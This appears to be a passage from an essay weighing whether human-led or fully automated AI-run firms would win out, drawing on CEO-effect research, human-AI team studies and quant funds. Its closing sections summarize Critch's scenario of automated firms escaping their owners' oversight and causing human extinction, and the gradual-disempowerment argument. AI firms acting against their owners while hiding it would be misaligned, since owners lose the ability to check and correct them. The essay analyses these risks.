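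Most estimates of the CEO effect, the share of the variance in firms' performance explained by who is chief executive, are near 15 percent. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, describe a typical result, from a 2007 study by Crossland and Hambrick. The chief executive explained 13.4 percent of the variance, the firm 19.1 percent, the industry 11.8 percent and the year 3.6 percent. The other 52.1 percent was unexplained.

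That sounds small, but variance is an average of squared differences. Taking the square root turns it back into percentage points of profit:

*gain from a good chief executive = √(CEO effect × variance of return on assets)*

A "good" chief executive here is one standard deviation above average, or better than about 84 percent of chief executives if their quality follows a bell curve. In Quigley and Graffin's data on 1,399 American firms from 1993 to 2012, the variance is about 63 and the average return is 4.6 percent.

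| CEO effect | Gain in return on assets | Gain per year with $10 billion of assets |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.6 points | $160 million |
| 15% | 3.1 points | $310 million |
| 22% | 3.7 points | $370 million |

Even the lowest figure is about a third of the average firm's profit. But a chief executive equally far below average costs the firm as much as a good one gains it. The CEO effect measures how much chief executives differ from one another, so it can't show that a person has to do the job. If anything, a large effect gives firms more reason to hand the job to an AI that consistently performs like the 84th-percentile executive.

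Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers from 2004 to 2017. They found that the other managers had important effects, though smaller than those of chief executives. In Branwen's pyramid, AIs would hold the other managers' posts.

### How much of the CEO effect is luck?

If a chief executive stays for five years, the firm's average result over those years will rarely match its usual level exactly, even if the executive had no effect. In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014), Fitza argued that earlier studies had counted such chance differences as effects of the CEO. As Quigley and Graffin describe his test, he replaced the real profits with random numbers and repeated the analysis. The real data gave a CEO effect of 17.7 percent, and the random numbers gave 13.3 percent. He concluded that only 4 to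 5 percent was clearly distinguishable from chance.

Quigley and Graffin repeated the test on a slightly different sample and got 18 percent from the real data and 11 percent from random numbers. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same figure for chance:

*share due to chance = (chief executives − firms) / yearly results*

The sample had 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 firms and 20,348 yearly results, which gives 10.9 percent. The method attributes more to leadership when firms change leaders more often, whatever the leaders do.

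But subtracting all of this from the real estimate would overcorrect, because random numbers are all noise, while noise makes up only about half the variation in real profits. Chance should therefore add about 6 points to the real estimate, which leaves about 12. Quigley and Graffin used a standard correction that gave 13 percent for the real data and zero for the random numbers. Their preferred method, multilevel modelling, estimates the spread among chief executives directly and gave 22 percent for the real data and 0.1 percent for the random numbers.

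Fitza disagreed. In the subtitle of his reply, *How Much Do CEOs Really Matter?* (2017), he wrote that the effect "is mostly due to chance".

Neither correction removes luck that lasts for years. The random numbers were new each year, but real luck can last for most of an executive's time in office. These studies remove an average for each year and an average for each industry, but that doesn't remove a boom in a single industry. If oil prices soar for five years, oil companies' better results count as the effect of whoever is running them. The true effect is therefore probably below 22 percent, but Fitza's 4 percent looks too low.

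### What happens when the chief executive is in hospital

Researchers can't assign chief executives to firms at random, but studying what happens when one falls ill comes closer to an experiment. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses records from 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to compare how firms did when their chief executives spent time in hospital and when they did not. Because the same person runs the same firm in both periods, the comparison avoids the problem that better firms may attract better leaders.

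Chief executives' hospital stays significantly affected their firms' profitability and investment. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that depend on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect on performance.

A failing business might make its owner ill, which would produce the same pattern even if the owner's absence did no damage. Bennedsen and colleagues partly addressed this in an earlier draft of the research, from 2010. They found that firms also declined after deaths in the chief executive's family, which business troubles are much less likely to cause. They found no such decline after the deaths of board members.

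This is good evidence that chief executives do something useful, but probably not that their vision matters. A two-week absence shouldn't do much harm to a ten-year strategy, but it does disrupt daily work, such as approving a purchase, calming a large customer or settling an argument between managers. INSEAD, Bennedsen's business school, describes the firms as small and medium-sized, and the boss of such a firm often does a lot of this work personally. An AI could do some of it and would not be absent because of illness.

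### Founders and the example of Steve Jobs

Founders are the closest thing in the data to Branwen's visionary, but CEO-effect studies leave many of them out. Quigley and Graffin, like Fitza, dropped every firm that had only one chief executive throughout the period, because the method can't separate that person's effect from the firm's. This rule excludes Amazon, which Jeff Bezos ran the whole time. The method can also attribute a founder's lasting achievements to the firm, since good products and a strong brand keep earning money after the founder leaves.

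Studies of founders tend to favour them. In 2009 the economist Rüdiger Fahlenbrach reported that founders ran 11 percent of the largest listed American firms. From 1993 to 2002, shares in those firms beat a benchmark by 8.3 percent a year, or 4.4 percent after adjusting for other differences between the firms and their leaders. Founders' firms also spent more on research, as one would expect from leaders who plan for the long term.

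But a founder who still runs one of the country's largest companies has already succeeded. Most start-ups never get that far, and investors often replace founders who are doing badly. The result supports keeping a founder who has built a large firm, but it is much weaker evidence that a typical person with a bold plan would improve a firm of AIs.

Jobs is harder to dismiss because he succeeded more than once, with Apple's early computers, the film studio Pixar and then Apple again. Luck alone could still produce a record like his. If 10,000 founders each make three attempts with a 5 percent chance of great success each time, about one of them will succeed all three times. The attempts also aren't independent, since fame after the first success attracts money and talented staff.

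Jobs's career also shows how hard it is to recognize such a person in advance. By 1993 he had lost a power struggle at Apple, and his next company, NeXT, had stopped making computers after poor sales. Pixar had not yet released a feature film. A board looking for a visionary that year could easily have passed him over. Owners who want a human at the top will have similar information when they choose, so they can expect to gain the average result of such choices, not the result of hiring Jobs.

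### When a person improves on AI's decisions

Even an excellent chief executive might add nothing to an even better AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two combined. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

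On average, combinations of humans and AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone, which would put the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results. Combinations tended to fall short on decisions and showed more promise in creating content. They also did better where people already outperformed AI.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the paper is now mostly of historical interest. Much of the AI in them was far weaker than today's, and few of the people had worked with it for long. The standard of comparison is also strict, because a team that does better than the person alone still falls short if the AI alone does better than the team. But that is the right standard for a firm deciding whether to keep a person involved.

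Arithmetic explains why a combination can do worse. Branwen's chief executive approves or rejects what the AIs propose, so for yes-or-no decisions:

*team's correct decisions = AI's correct decisions + errors the person corrects − correct decisions the person overturns*

Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right. A person who corrects 4 of its 10 errors but overturns 9 good decisions brings the total down to 85. The person helps only if they overturn fewer than 4 of the 90 good decisions. If the AI improves to 98 and the person still catches 40 percent of its errors, they must overturn fewer than about one good decision in 120 to help. A veto gets harder to use well as AI gets better, unless the person saves it for cases where a mistake would be disastrous, because the benefit of stopping one ruinous merger could outweigh the harm from many unnecessary refusals.

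A person can also contribute without having a veto. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to doctors and models making different kinds of errors, which cancel out.

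How different the errors have to be depends on how far behind the person is. If a firm simply averages two forecasts, the typical error of the average is:

*½ × √(a² + p² + 2 × r × a × p)*

Here *a* and *p* are the typical errors of the AI and the person, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging helps as long as the person's typical error is less than 73 percent larger than the AI's. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 30 percent. In the Kickstarter test, adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's made the result worse because the investor's errors were either too large or too correlated with Gemini's.

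The person at the top can therefore improve a firm's results without having better judgement than the AI, as long as they make different mistakes and the firm gives their opinion the right weight. This is a more modest role than the one Branwen describes, and it may not last, because a chief executive who reads the AI's analysis before forming a view will probably start to make the AI's mistakes.

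### Using AI to pick the better start-up

Unlike medical cases, business strategy questions seldom have known answers. Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, tested whether AI improves people's strategic foresight. They showed the Kickstarter pitches of two start-ups to 348 people with experience of strategic decisions. One start-up was selling a water-filter bottle and the other a charger for power sockets. The bottle company had raised its money, delivered on time and later sold through shops, while the charger company had failed at all three.

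Some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes to evaluate each start-up. The table gives the share who picked the bottle.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per start-up | 54% | 65% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Across both rows, 58 percent were right without AI and 65 percent with it, and the margin of error for that difference runs from 3 points worse with AI to 18 points better. Everyone judged the same two companies, so the result may depend on that pair.

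The effects on how people thought were much clearer. Without a time limit, people considered an average of 9.4 kinds of factor with AI and 4.1 without it, though they covered them in less detail with AI. They also felt more overloaded, remembered fewer of their own points and felt less that the analysis was their own. That last effect could matter for a leader who is valuable partly because staff and suppliers can see their conviction.

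Kanis and colleagues did not test the chatbot choosing alone, so their experiment can't show whether the people added anything. The chatbot also had instructions to use only information from the pitches, which limited what else it could contribute about the market.

### Chess teams

Chess is the usual example of people adding something to a machine that is already better than they are. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Much of his advantage disappeared once both players had a machine to check their tactics.

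In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed teams with any mix of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to how well they decided which positions the programs should examine more deeply and what to do when the programs disagreed. That skill is closer to managing a team of analysts than to having a vision of the game.

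Teams of people and computers kept winning some freestyle chess events into the early 2010s, so people seem to have remained useful for more than a decade after the best machine overtook the best person. Their contribution then shrank as the programs improved. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws, so any skill the human players still have rarely decides a game.

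The freestyle chess tournaments and the draws are both weak evidence of how much a person adds to a chess program. There were few tournaments, teams chose whether to enter, and some had better hardware than others. Nobody ran a large experiment in which the same program played with and without a person. The draws are ambiguous because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, which would hide anything a person still added.

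People could stay useful for longer in business than in chess, because the rules of business change and nobody can list all the possible moves. It is also harder to tell when people in business have stopped being useful. Csaszar, quoted in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, points out that chess has world champions for AI to beat, while strategic foresight has no clearly identified best human.

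### Investment funds run by rules

Quantitative funds, also called systematic funds, trade by rules and statistical models, while managers of discretionary funds decide case by case. The two kinds of fund have competed for decades. Both report their returns, so comparing them is a fairer test of what human judgment adds than most businesses can offer.

Neither systematic hedge funds, which trade by rules, nor discretionary ones, where managers make the decisions, do better in every market. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared the two from 1996 to 2014 by their alpha, the return beyond what their exposure to market risks would predict. LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, gives the results after fees. Among macro funds, which bet on things like currencies and interest rates, systematic funds had an alpha of 4.9 percent a year and discretionary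 funds 1.6 percent. Among funds that trade shares, systematic funds had 1.1 percent and discretionary funds 1.2 percent. Most of the *Man vs. Machine* researchers worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds, although the near-tie in shares does little to promote such funds.

*Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models* (Chuang and Kuan, 2025) similarly found that systematic macro funds, which follow rules, did better on average from 1994 to 2015 than discretionary ones, which are run by human judgment. But a larger share of the discretionary macro funds had an alpha too high to put down to luck, about 15 percent against 10 percent in one of the paper's main tests, which bears on the search for a visionary. Discretionary managers also had the higher average alpha in funds that look for undervalued companies.

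Market conditions also matter. According to the CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental–Quant Divide* (2022), Simona Abis's study of American stock funds from 2000 to 2017 found that discretionary funds did better during recessions and quantitative funds did better at other times. When conditions change, a person can drop an approach that a model trained on calmer years would keep applying. However, *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* (Huang and You, 2026) summarizes her result as nearly the opposite, with quantitative funds ahead in volatile markets, so her study is a shaky basis for a general rule.

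Quantitative funds have also struggled without a recession. RQI Investors' *Lessons from the Quant Winter* cites figures showing that only about 15 percent of them outperformed in 2018 and 2019, compared with over 60 percent in 2017. In June and July 2025 they lost an estimated 4.2 percent while American shares rose by about 8 percent, according to MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble*. MSCI attributes the losses to many funds holding the same positions and selling them together. Firms that all take direction from the same few AI models could have similar problems.

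Machine-learning models find their own patterns in data. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, trained one to predict share returns from company accounts, filings and news, then measured how closely the holdings of about 5,000 American funds matched its predictions. From 2002 to 2022, the tenth of funds that matched best beat the tenth that matched worst by 2.4 to 3.0 percent a year, after adjusting for risk.

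Hu and colleagues credit managers who combine machine learning with their own expertise. The best-matching funds traded less than one would expect from the model's short-lived signals, so someone was apparently choosing which signals to act on. But a fund can match the predictions without using machine learning if its managers pick good shares by other means. Funds that matched well tended to employ more AI specialists, but the number of specialists no longer predicted performance once Hu and colleagues took the match into account.

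Huang and You provide the best evidence from funds on myopia. They followed American funds from 2010 to 2023 and counted a fund as an AI adopter once it hired a manager with AI expertise. After the hire, the fund's trades predicted changes in companies' earnings better than before over the next year, but worse two to three years ahead. This held even for stocks that the fund owned throughout. Adopters also went from replacing about 60 percent of their portfolios each year to about 81 percent, while similar funds without AI hardly changed.

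The managers chose this shift, although it looks like Branwen's prediction coming true. Huang and You describe it as a rational response to tools that work best over short time spans, where there are more past cases to learn from and profits arrive sooner. Most of the period also came before language models, which can read both a company's plans and its numbers.

People design the models in a quantitative fund, decide when to replace them and, according to the CFA Institute post, often override them, so the contest between funds does not test a firm without people at the top. A quantitative fund is much like a human-led AI firm whose leaders have stopped approving each decision. The record of such funds suggests that a person who looks at "every individual thing" adds little on average, and that people are more useful for noticing when the rules no longer fit.

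## Would competition favour human-led or fully automated firms?

A person who notices when the rules no longer fit may still hurt the firm more than they help it, if waiting for them lets rivals move first. Branwen expected human-led firms to win anyway. His interviewer, Patel, later argued that fully automated firms would have advantages no earlier firm has had, several of them because a firm can copy an AI manager but not a human one.

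### When a human edge would win

Branwen's conclusion follows if three things are true:

- The person judges better than the AI, or at least improves on what the AI would choose alone.
- The better choices raise profit before rivals have taken the customers or the money has run out.
- Rivals can't copy the person's judgement or teach it to an AI.

A chief executive with good judgement can make a sound long-term investment and still see the firm fail before it pays off. Suppose the firm spends $20 million a year for five years on a product that then earns $60 million a year. The product pays for itself within two years of its launch. But if a rival spends the same $20 million a year on lower prices, the firm may lose so many customers that it fails before the launch. Its owners also have to wait five years for any return on the investment, so their patience matters as much as the chief executive's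 judgement.

A visionary firm can also lose its advantage when rivals copy its product. Once the product is on sale, rivals can see that it was a good idea. If AI lets one of them build its own version in a month, the visionary firm earns extra profit for only that month, unless it has patents, a strong brand or long contracts. A myopic firm may therefore be able to compete by copying quickly, without any vision of its own.

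A person whose judgement is scarce can also demand most of its value to the firm as pay. The firm would then keep employing that person but be no more profitable than its rivals.

### Patel's case for the fully automated firm

Patel's January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can. He argues that people focus too much on how smart a single AI will be and overlook the advantages AIs have because they are digital. He gave his picture of these firms a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

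An AI firm that wanted another excellent engineer could copy one it already had, whereas a firm today has to find, hire and train a new one. Google, for example, could run a million AIs as good as Jeff Dean, one of its most admired engineers, with all his unwritten knowledge. Because the firm would spread the cost of training across all the copies, it could afford to train them far more deeply than any person is trained.

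An automated firm could copy whole teams as well. Branwen had also expected this in the 2024 interview, where he imagined a standard package containing, say, a programmer, a manager, a secretary and a lawyer. The firm would make random changes to copies of the package and keep whichever copies worked best, even if nobody knew why those minds worked well together.

Patel expects copying to change management even more than labour. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, relies on summaries because he can't follow hundreds of products himself. Patel imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialized copies of itself and absorbs what they learn. Those copies could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its software and answer every customer. Because the decisions at the top are the most valuable, Patel thinks spending $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar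 could be worthwhile, partly to simulate how regulators and competitors would respond to a plan.

The last big advantage the essay claims for fully automated firms is evolution. Patel quotes Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer was that companies consist of people, so they can't reliably reproduce their culture or even preserve it as they age. Patel uses this argument in favour of fully automated firms, which could copy themselves exactly, although Branwen expected such firms to lose.

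Most of these advantages don't require removing the person at the top, though.

| Advantage | Could a human-led AI firm have it? |
|---|---|
| Copies of the best workers and teams | Yes |
| Copies of one AI in every middle-management post | Yes |
| A central AI that learns from all the copies | Yes, but the person can take in only a summary |
| Exact copies of the whole firm | No |

The last two rows matter most to whether human-led firms could compete. A chief executive who overrules the central AI acts on far less information than the AI has, and one who leads a hundred copies of a firm can give each copy only a hundredth of their attention.

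Patel probably overstates how smoothly the copies would cooperate. He expects almost no misunderstandings and no workers with goals of their own. But in Anthropic's shop, the AI shopkeeper and the AI chief executive ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

He concedes a bigger problem, which is that the AI managers would know everything about the firm and its shareholders would know roughly nothing. The shareholders might therefore want someone they trust inside the firm, even someone with no special vision. That person could reassure them only by understanding the firm well enough to notice when something was wrong.

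Patel also considers whether one firm would end up running the whole economy. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because organizing work inside them can be cheaper than buying it on the market. If AI makes internal coordination very cheap, firms should grow. Patel still expects markets to matter, because firms need profits and losses as an outside test of their internal plans. If one firm grew large enough to avoid that test, competition would no longer determine who should run it.

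### A better judge against a wider search

An invented example shows how a worse judge can win by considering more options. Suppose the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. A judge's accuracy is the correlation between their ratings and the proposals' true quality. If the judge picks the proposal they rate highest out of *n*:

*expected quality of the pick = accuracy × expected highest of n draws from the bell curve*

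The highest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is 3.85. A person with an accuracy of 0.5 who reads 100 proposals would therefore pick one about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, on average. An AI with an accuracy of only 0.4 that reads 10,000 would pick one about 1.54 standard deviations above it. To match the AI, the person would need an accuracy of 0.61 or would have to read about 580 proposals.

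This logic underlies Csaszar's view that a rough evaluator combined with a very large search could do strategy. The example also favours the person, since the best model in the Kickstarter test was more accurate than the best investor.

But the person can use the AI's search. Suppose the AI reads all 10,000 proposals and the person chooses among the 100 it rates highest. The table assumes that the person's accuracy is 0.5 and that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

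| AI's accuracy | AI chooses alone | Person chooses from the AI's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.54 | 2.16 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 2.48 |
| 0.7 | 2.70 | 2.61 |

With the weakest AI, the combination does much better than either alone. Even a person with an accuracy of 0.22 would do about as well as that AI choosing alone, so the person doesn't need to be the better judge. As the AI improves, the benefit shrinks and then becomes a loss, because this person ignores how the AI ranked the last 100. Someone who gave that ranking the right weight would avoid the loss but add little.

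Pre-screening makes Branwen's chief executive worth keeping in this example, but another AI could do the same job. Two AIs with an accuracy of 0.4 and unrelated mistakes, each rating all 10,000 proposals, would reach about 2.02. Three would reach 2.32, more than the person and one AI. The case for keeping the person then depends on whether AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

Whether the AI or the person makes the better pick also depends on how much the proposals differ. If the AI's 10,000 proposals are minor variations on 100 ideas, the expected value of its pick falls to about 1.00, below what the person gets from 100 distinct proposals.

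The formula also applies to Patel's evolving firms. Suppose an owner launches 1,000 slightly different copies of an automated firm and keeps the one with the highest profit after a year. If first-year profit has a correlation of 0.3 with lasting quality, the winner's lasting quality will be about 0.97 standard deviations above the average copy's. The owner can then copy the winner and repeat the process, which no owner can do with a human chief executive. But selecting firms on yearly profit could produce the same myopia as training an AI on it. Selecting every ten years would reduce that myopia but allow only a tenth as many rounds.

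### What waiting for a person costs

Speed is the other place where a human chief executive could lose a firm its lead. In this invented example, a decision takes 100 days from proposal to result, and human approval accounts for 10 of them. AI does everything else 50 times faster:

*speed-up = 1 / (person's share of the time + remaining share / 50)*

Suppose a firm's work cycle takes 100 days, 10 of which go to human approval, and AI does the rest of the work 50 times faster. The other 90 days shrink to 1.8, so the whole cycle takes 11.8 days and the firm becomes about 8.5 times faster. If AI also does the approving, the cycle takes 2 days and the firm is 50 times faster. With a person approving everything, even infinitely fast AI could speed the firm up only tenfold.

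Over a year, the human-led firm completes about 31 cycles and the automated one about 182. Each cycle lets a firm learn about its customers but also risks a serious mistake. If 1 percent of cycles end in a mistake that destroys the firm, the automated firm has an 84 percent chance of destroying itself within the year, compared with 27 percent for the human-led firm. Speed therefore favours automation only when mistakes are rare enough or small enough to survive.

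The person can also review fewer decisions. If they review one in ten and leave the rest to AI, the average cycle takes about 3 days and the firm is 34 times faster.

Much of the delay in business comes from things other than approval. Suppose 60 of the 100 days are spent waiting for something AI can't speed up, such as concrete setting or customers using up what they bought. The human-led firm then needs 70.6 days per cycle and the automated firm 60.8, which makes the automated firm 16 percent faster instead of nearly six times as fast.

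Speed should matter most where rivals can respond within minutes or hours, as in share trading, online advertising and defending computer networks. Software makers have a little longer, but if a firm takes two weeks to approve a feature, three competitors could already offer it. In drug development, mining or aircraft manufacture, trials and construction take years, so a chief executive who takes two weeks to make a decision barely delays the project.

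The kind of decision matters as much as the industry. An online retailer may have to change its prices today but can take a month to decide whether to enter Brazil. Competition on speed would therefore push people out of frequent decisions long before rare ones, which include most decisions that call for vision.

### If every firm has the same AI

Firms that move fast and search widely could still all arrive at the same plan. David Wingate, Barclay Burns and the strategy scholar Jay Barney argue in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that AI will make firms more alike. A resource gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, unique to that firm and hard to imitate. AI is valuable, but every firm will be able to get it.

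Wingate, Burns and Barney give the example of start-ups that sell AI therapists. The start-ups all build on similar models, so their therapists perform about equally well. The winner will be the company that finds patients through a new partnership or builds a loyal network of customers. The three researchers call the remaining differences between firms "residual heterogeneity" and expect human creativity to be the main source. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney gives a simpler example, in which several people ask AI for seven new toothbrush ideas and all get the same seven.

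A firm can earn more by differing from its rivals, even if its idea is worse. Suppose ten firms equally share a market worth $90 million a year in profit, and nobody serves a smaller market worth $15 million. A firm that moves to the smaller market raises its annual profit from $9 million to $15 million. An AI could work this out too, so this is an argument for human direction only if AI is bad at differing from its rivals.

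There is some evidence that language models tend to make the same choices as one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded them for diverging, while people in the same position did diverge. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the models began with an extreme consensus, but whether it lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded. A real market would also discourage such consensus, because a firm's profits soon fall when it enters a crowded business.

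Buying AI from a different supplier may help less than hoped. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which developers choose which capabilities to invest in. In the model, developers that produce capabilities in similar ways end up with similar AI because they respond to the same evaluations. This similarity would also make it harder to find three AIs with unrelated mistakes, like those that outperformed the person in the earlier example.

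But current models differ in how they compete. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studied markets where language models set the prices. Models of roughly equal ability varied widely in how readily they colluded by keeping prices high instead of undercutting each other. A market where every seller used a different model was significantly less collusive than the average market where all sellers shared one. If firms end up using the same model, high prices might give a slower human-led rival more room to survive.

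Evidence from programming also suggests that people can use the same AI tools without their ideas becoming more alike. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site. As AI assistants spread, the wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no sign that people's approaches to the problems did. The contestants were people using AI, so the result is encouraging for human-led firms but is weak evidence about fully automated ones.

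In the debate published by Csaszar and colleagues, Csaszar rejects the convergence argument. He compares AI to the internet in 1995, when access was spreading but few firms saw what it made possible. Amazon and Google did, and they built lasting advantages through network effects, scale and proprietary data. He expects firms that redesign their decision-making around AI early to build lasting advantages too. Karim Lakhani similarly argued that the advantage comes from learning to use a tool well, which takes an organization time.

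The reply is convincing about firms but doesn't settle whether human leaders would keep an edge. Amazon and Google had human founders who imagined something before others did, which fits Branwen's picture well. But data and scale are advantages whoever is in charge, and a fully automated firm could own both. Barney and Martin Reeves, in an extract published by the BCG Henderson Institute, allow that AI could amplify an advantage that rivals can't replicate. A distinctive human leader is one such advantage, but so are patents, brands and exclusive data.

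Wingate, Burns and Barney share Felin's doubt that AI can go far beyond what it has seen, but their argument about equal access doesn't depend on that doubt. Even a brilliant AI gives a firm no lead over rivals that all have it too. The argument does depend on developers continuing to sell their best models. A developer that kept its strongest AI for its own businesses could give them an advantage that other firms couldn't buy.

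### Competition that removes people anyway

So far, a firm keeps its human leader if that person earns it more than they cost. Some researchers think competition could end human direction of firms even if most people, including many owners, would prefer to keep it.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described how competition could favour fully automated firms in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, software that recommends better business decisions becomes good enough to manage staff directly. It replaces managers in nearly every industry, and sometimes chief executives. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other in materials, construction and manufacturing, until the firms in this "production web" no longer need anything from other companies. Other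 software and robots then replace the remaining workers.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and the firms still end up fully automated. He concludes that competitive pressure to produce more drives the result, and that who takes which step matters little. If he is right, the order of automation affects who loses a job first and how long the transition lasts, but not whether a person stays in charge.

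Critch's scenario ends in human extinction. The firms' actual goals are whatever their early training happened to instil, and their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. Cheap goods make it hard to prove any harm in court. Eventually the firms use up resources that people need to live. Critch uses the scenario to illustrate a mechanism and does not estimate how likely it is.

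*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people as workers and customers. As AI replaces people's work, that dependence weakens, and so does people's influence, even if no AI seizes power or disobeys anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply, which could make companies with strict human oversight uncompetitive. They add that employers pay taxes on human labour and follow many rules about it, while few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI. Firms and workers may also stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace, which would make the replacement harder to avoid.

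Their argument depends heavily on the size of the penalty for oversight, which they don't estimate. In the speed example, the penalty ranged from nearly sixfold to 16 percent. Competition can also take a long time to remove the losing side. Rule-based and discretionary funds have competed for decades, and both still exist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long pause in that progress could leave firms partly automated for years.

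### Owners, customers and regulators

Owners could choose to keep a person in charge. A private owner with no need to raise money can accept a lower return, though the shortfall compounds. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal capital and reinvest all their profits, and the human-led ones earn 8 percent a year. If the automated ones earn 10 percent, the human-led group will still own 41 percent of the combined capital after twenty years. If they earn 20 percent, its share will be 11 percent. The human-led firms grow more than fourfold in both cases, so they can lose share without going bankrupt.

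Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a milder outcome of this kind, in which people remain rich, perhaps richer than ever, but make a shrinking share of the economy's decisions.

Ownership also gives a reason to doubt Critch's ending. A fully automated firm that did what its shareholders wanted could trade as quickly as any other and pay them the profits. People would lose control of daily business but keep the benefits and the power to change course. The production web becomes dangerous when firms stop doing what their owners want and the owners can't tell, the same gap in knowledge that worried Patel. Better ways to check what AI managers are doing would protect owners more than a figurehead chief executive would.

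Customers could pay more for human direction. If keeping a person in charge raises a firm's costs by 3 percent and its customers will pay 5 percent extra, the firm can keep its human leader indefinitely. Such a premium seems plausible for restaurants, fashion or films, where people care who made the choices, but much less plausible for steel or cloud storage. A purchasing department run by AI would presumably buy whatever was cheapest.

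Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that customers will keep their influence. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, but most households pay for it out of wages. If AI takes over most paid work, people will have less to spend unless they own shares or governments share out the gains.

Regulation can remove the competitive disadvantage of human review by imposing the same delay on every firm. An airline can't undercut its rivals by flying passengers without pilots, because no airline is allowed to. A rule that a person must approve certain decisions could work the same way if it required a real review, not just the human signature that laws on directors already ensure.

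In one version of Critch's story, some countries attract automated firms with looser rules and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen their own rules or lose importance. Governments of large markets can partly resist this pressure by applying their rules to anyone who sells there, including foreign firms. Such rules are easier to enforce on a product an inspector can test than on a decision made inside a company abroad.

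Kulveit and colleagues also argue that companies can use their profits from automation to lobby against such rules, and that a government has less reason to resist if it gets most of its taxes from AI businesses. Asking the state to protect human control of firms makes people more dependent on the state, when it may need their work and taxes less.
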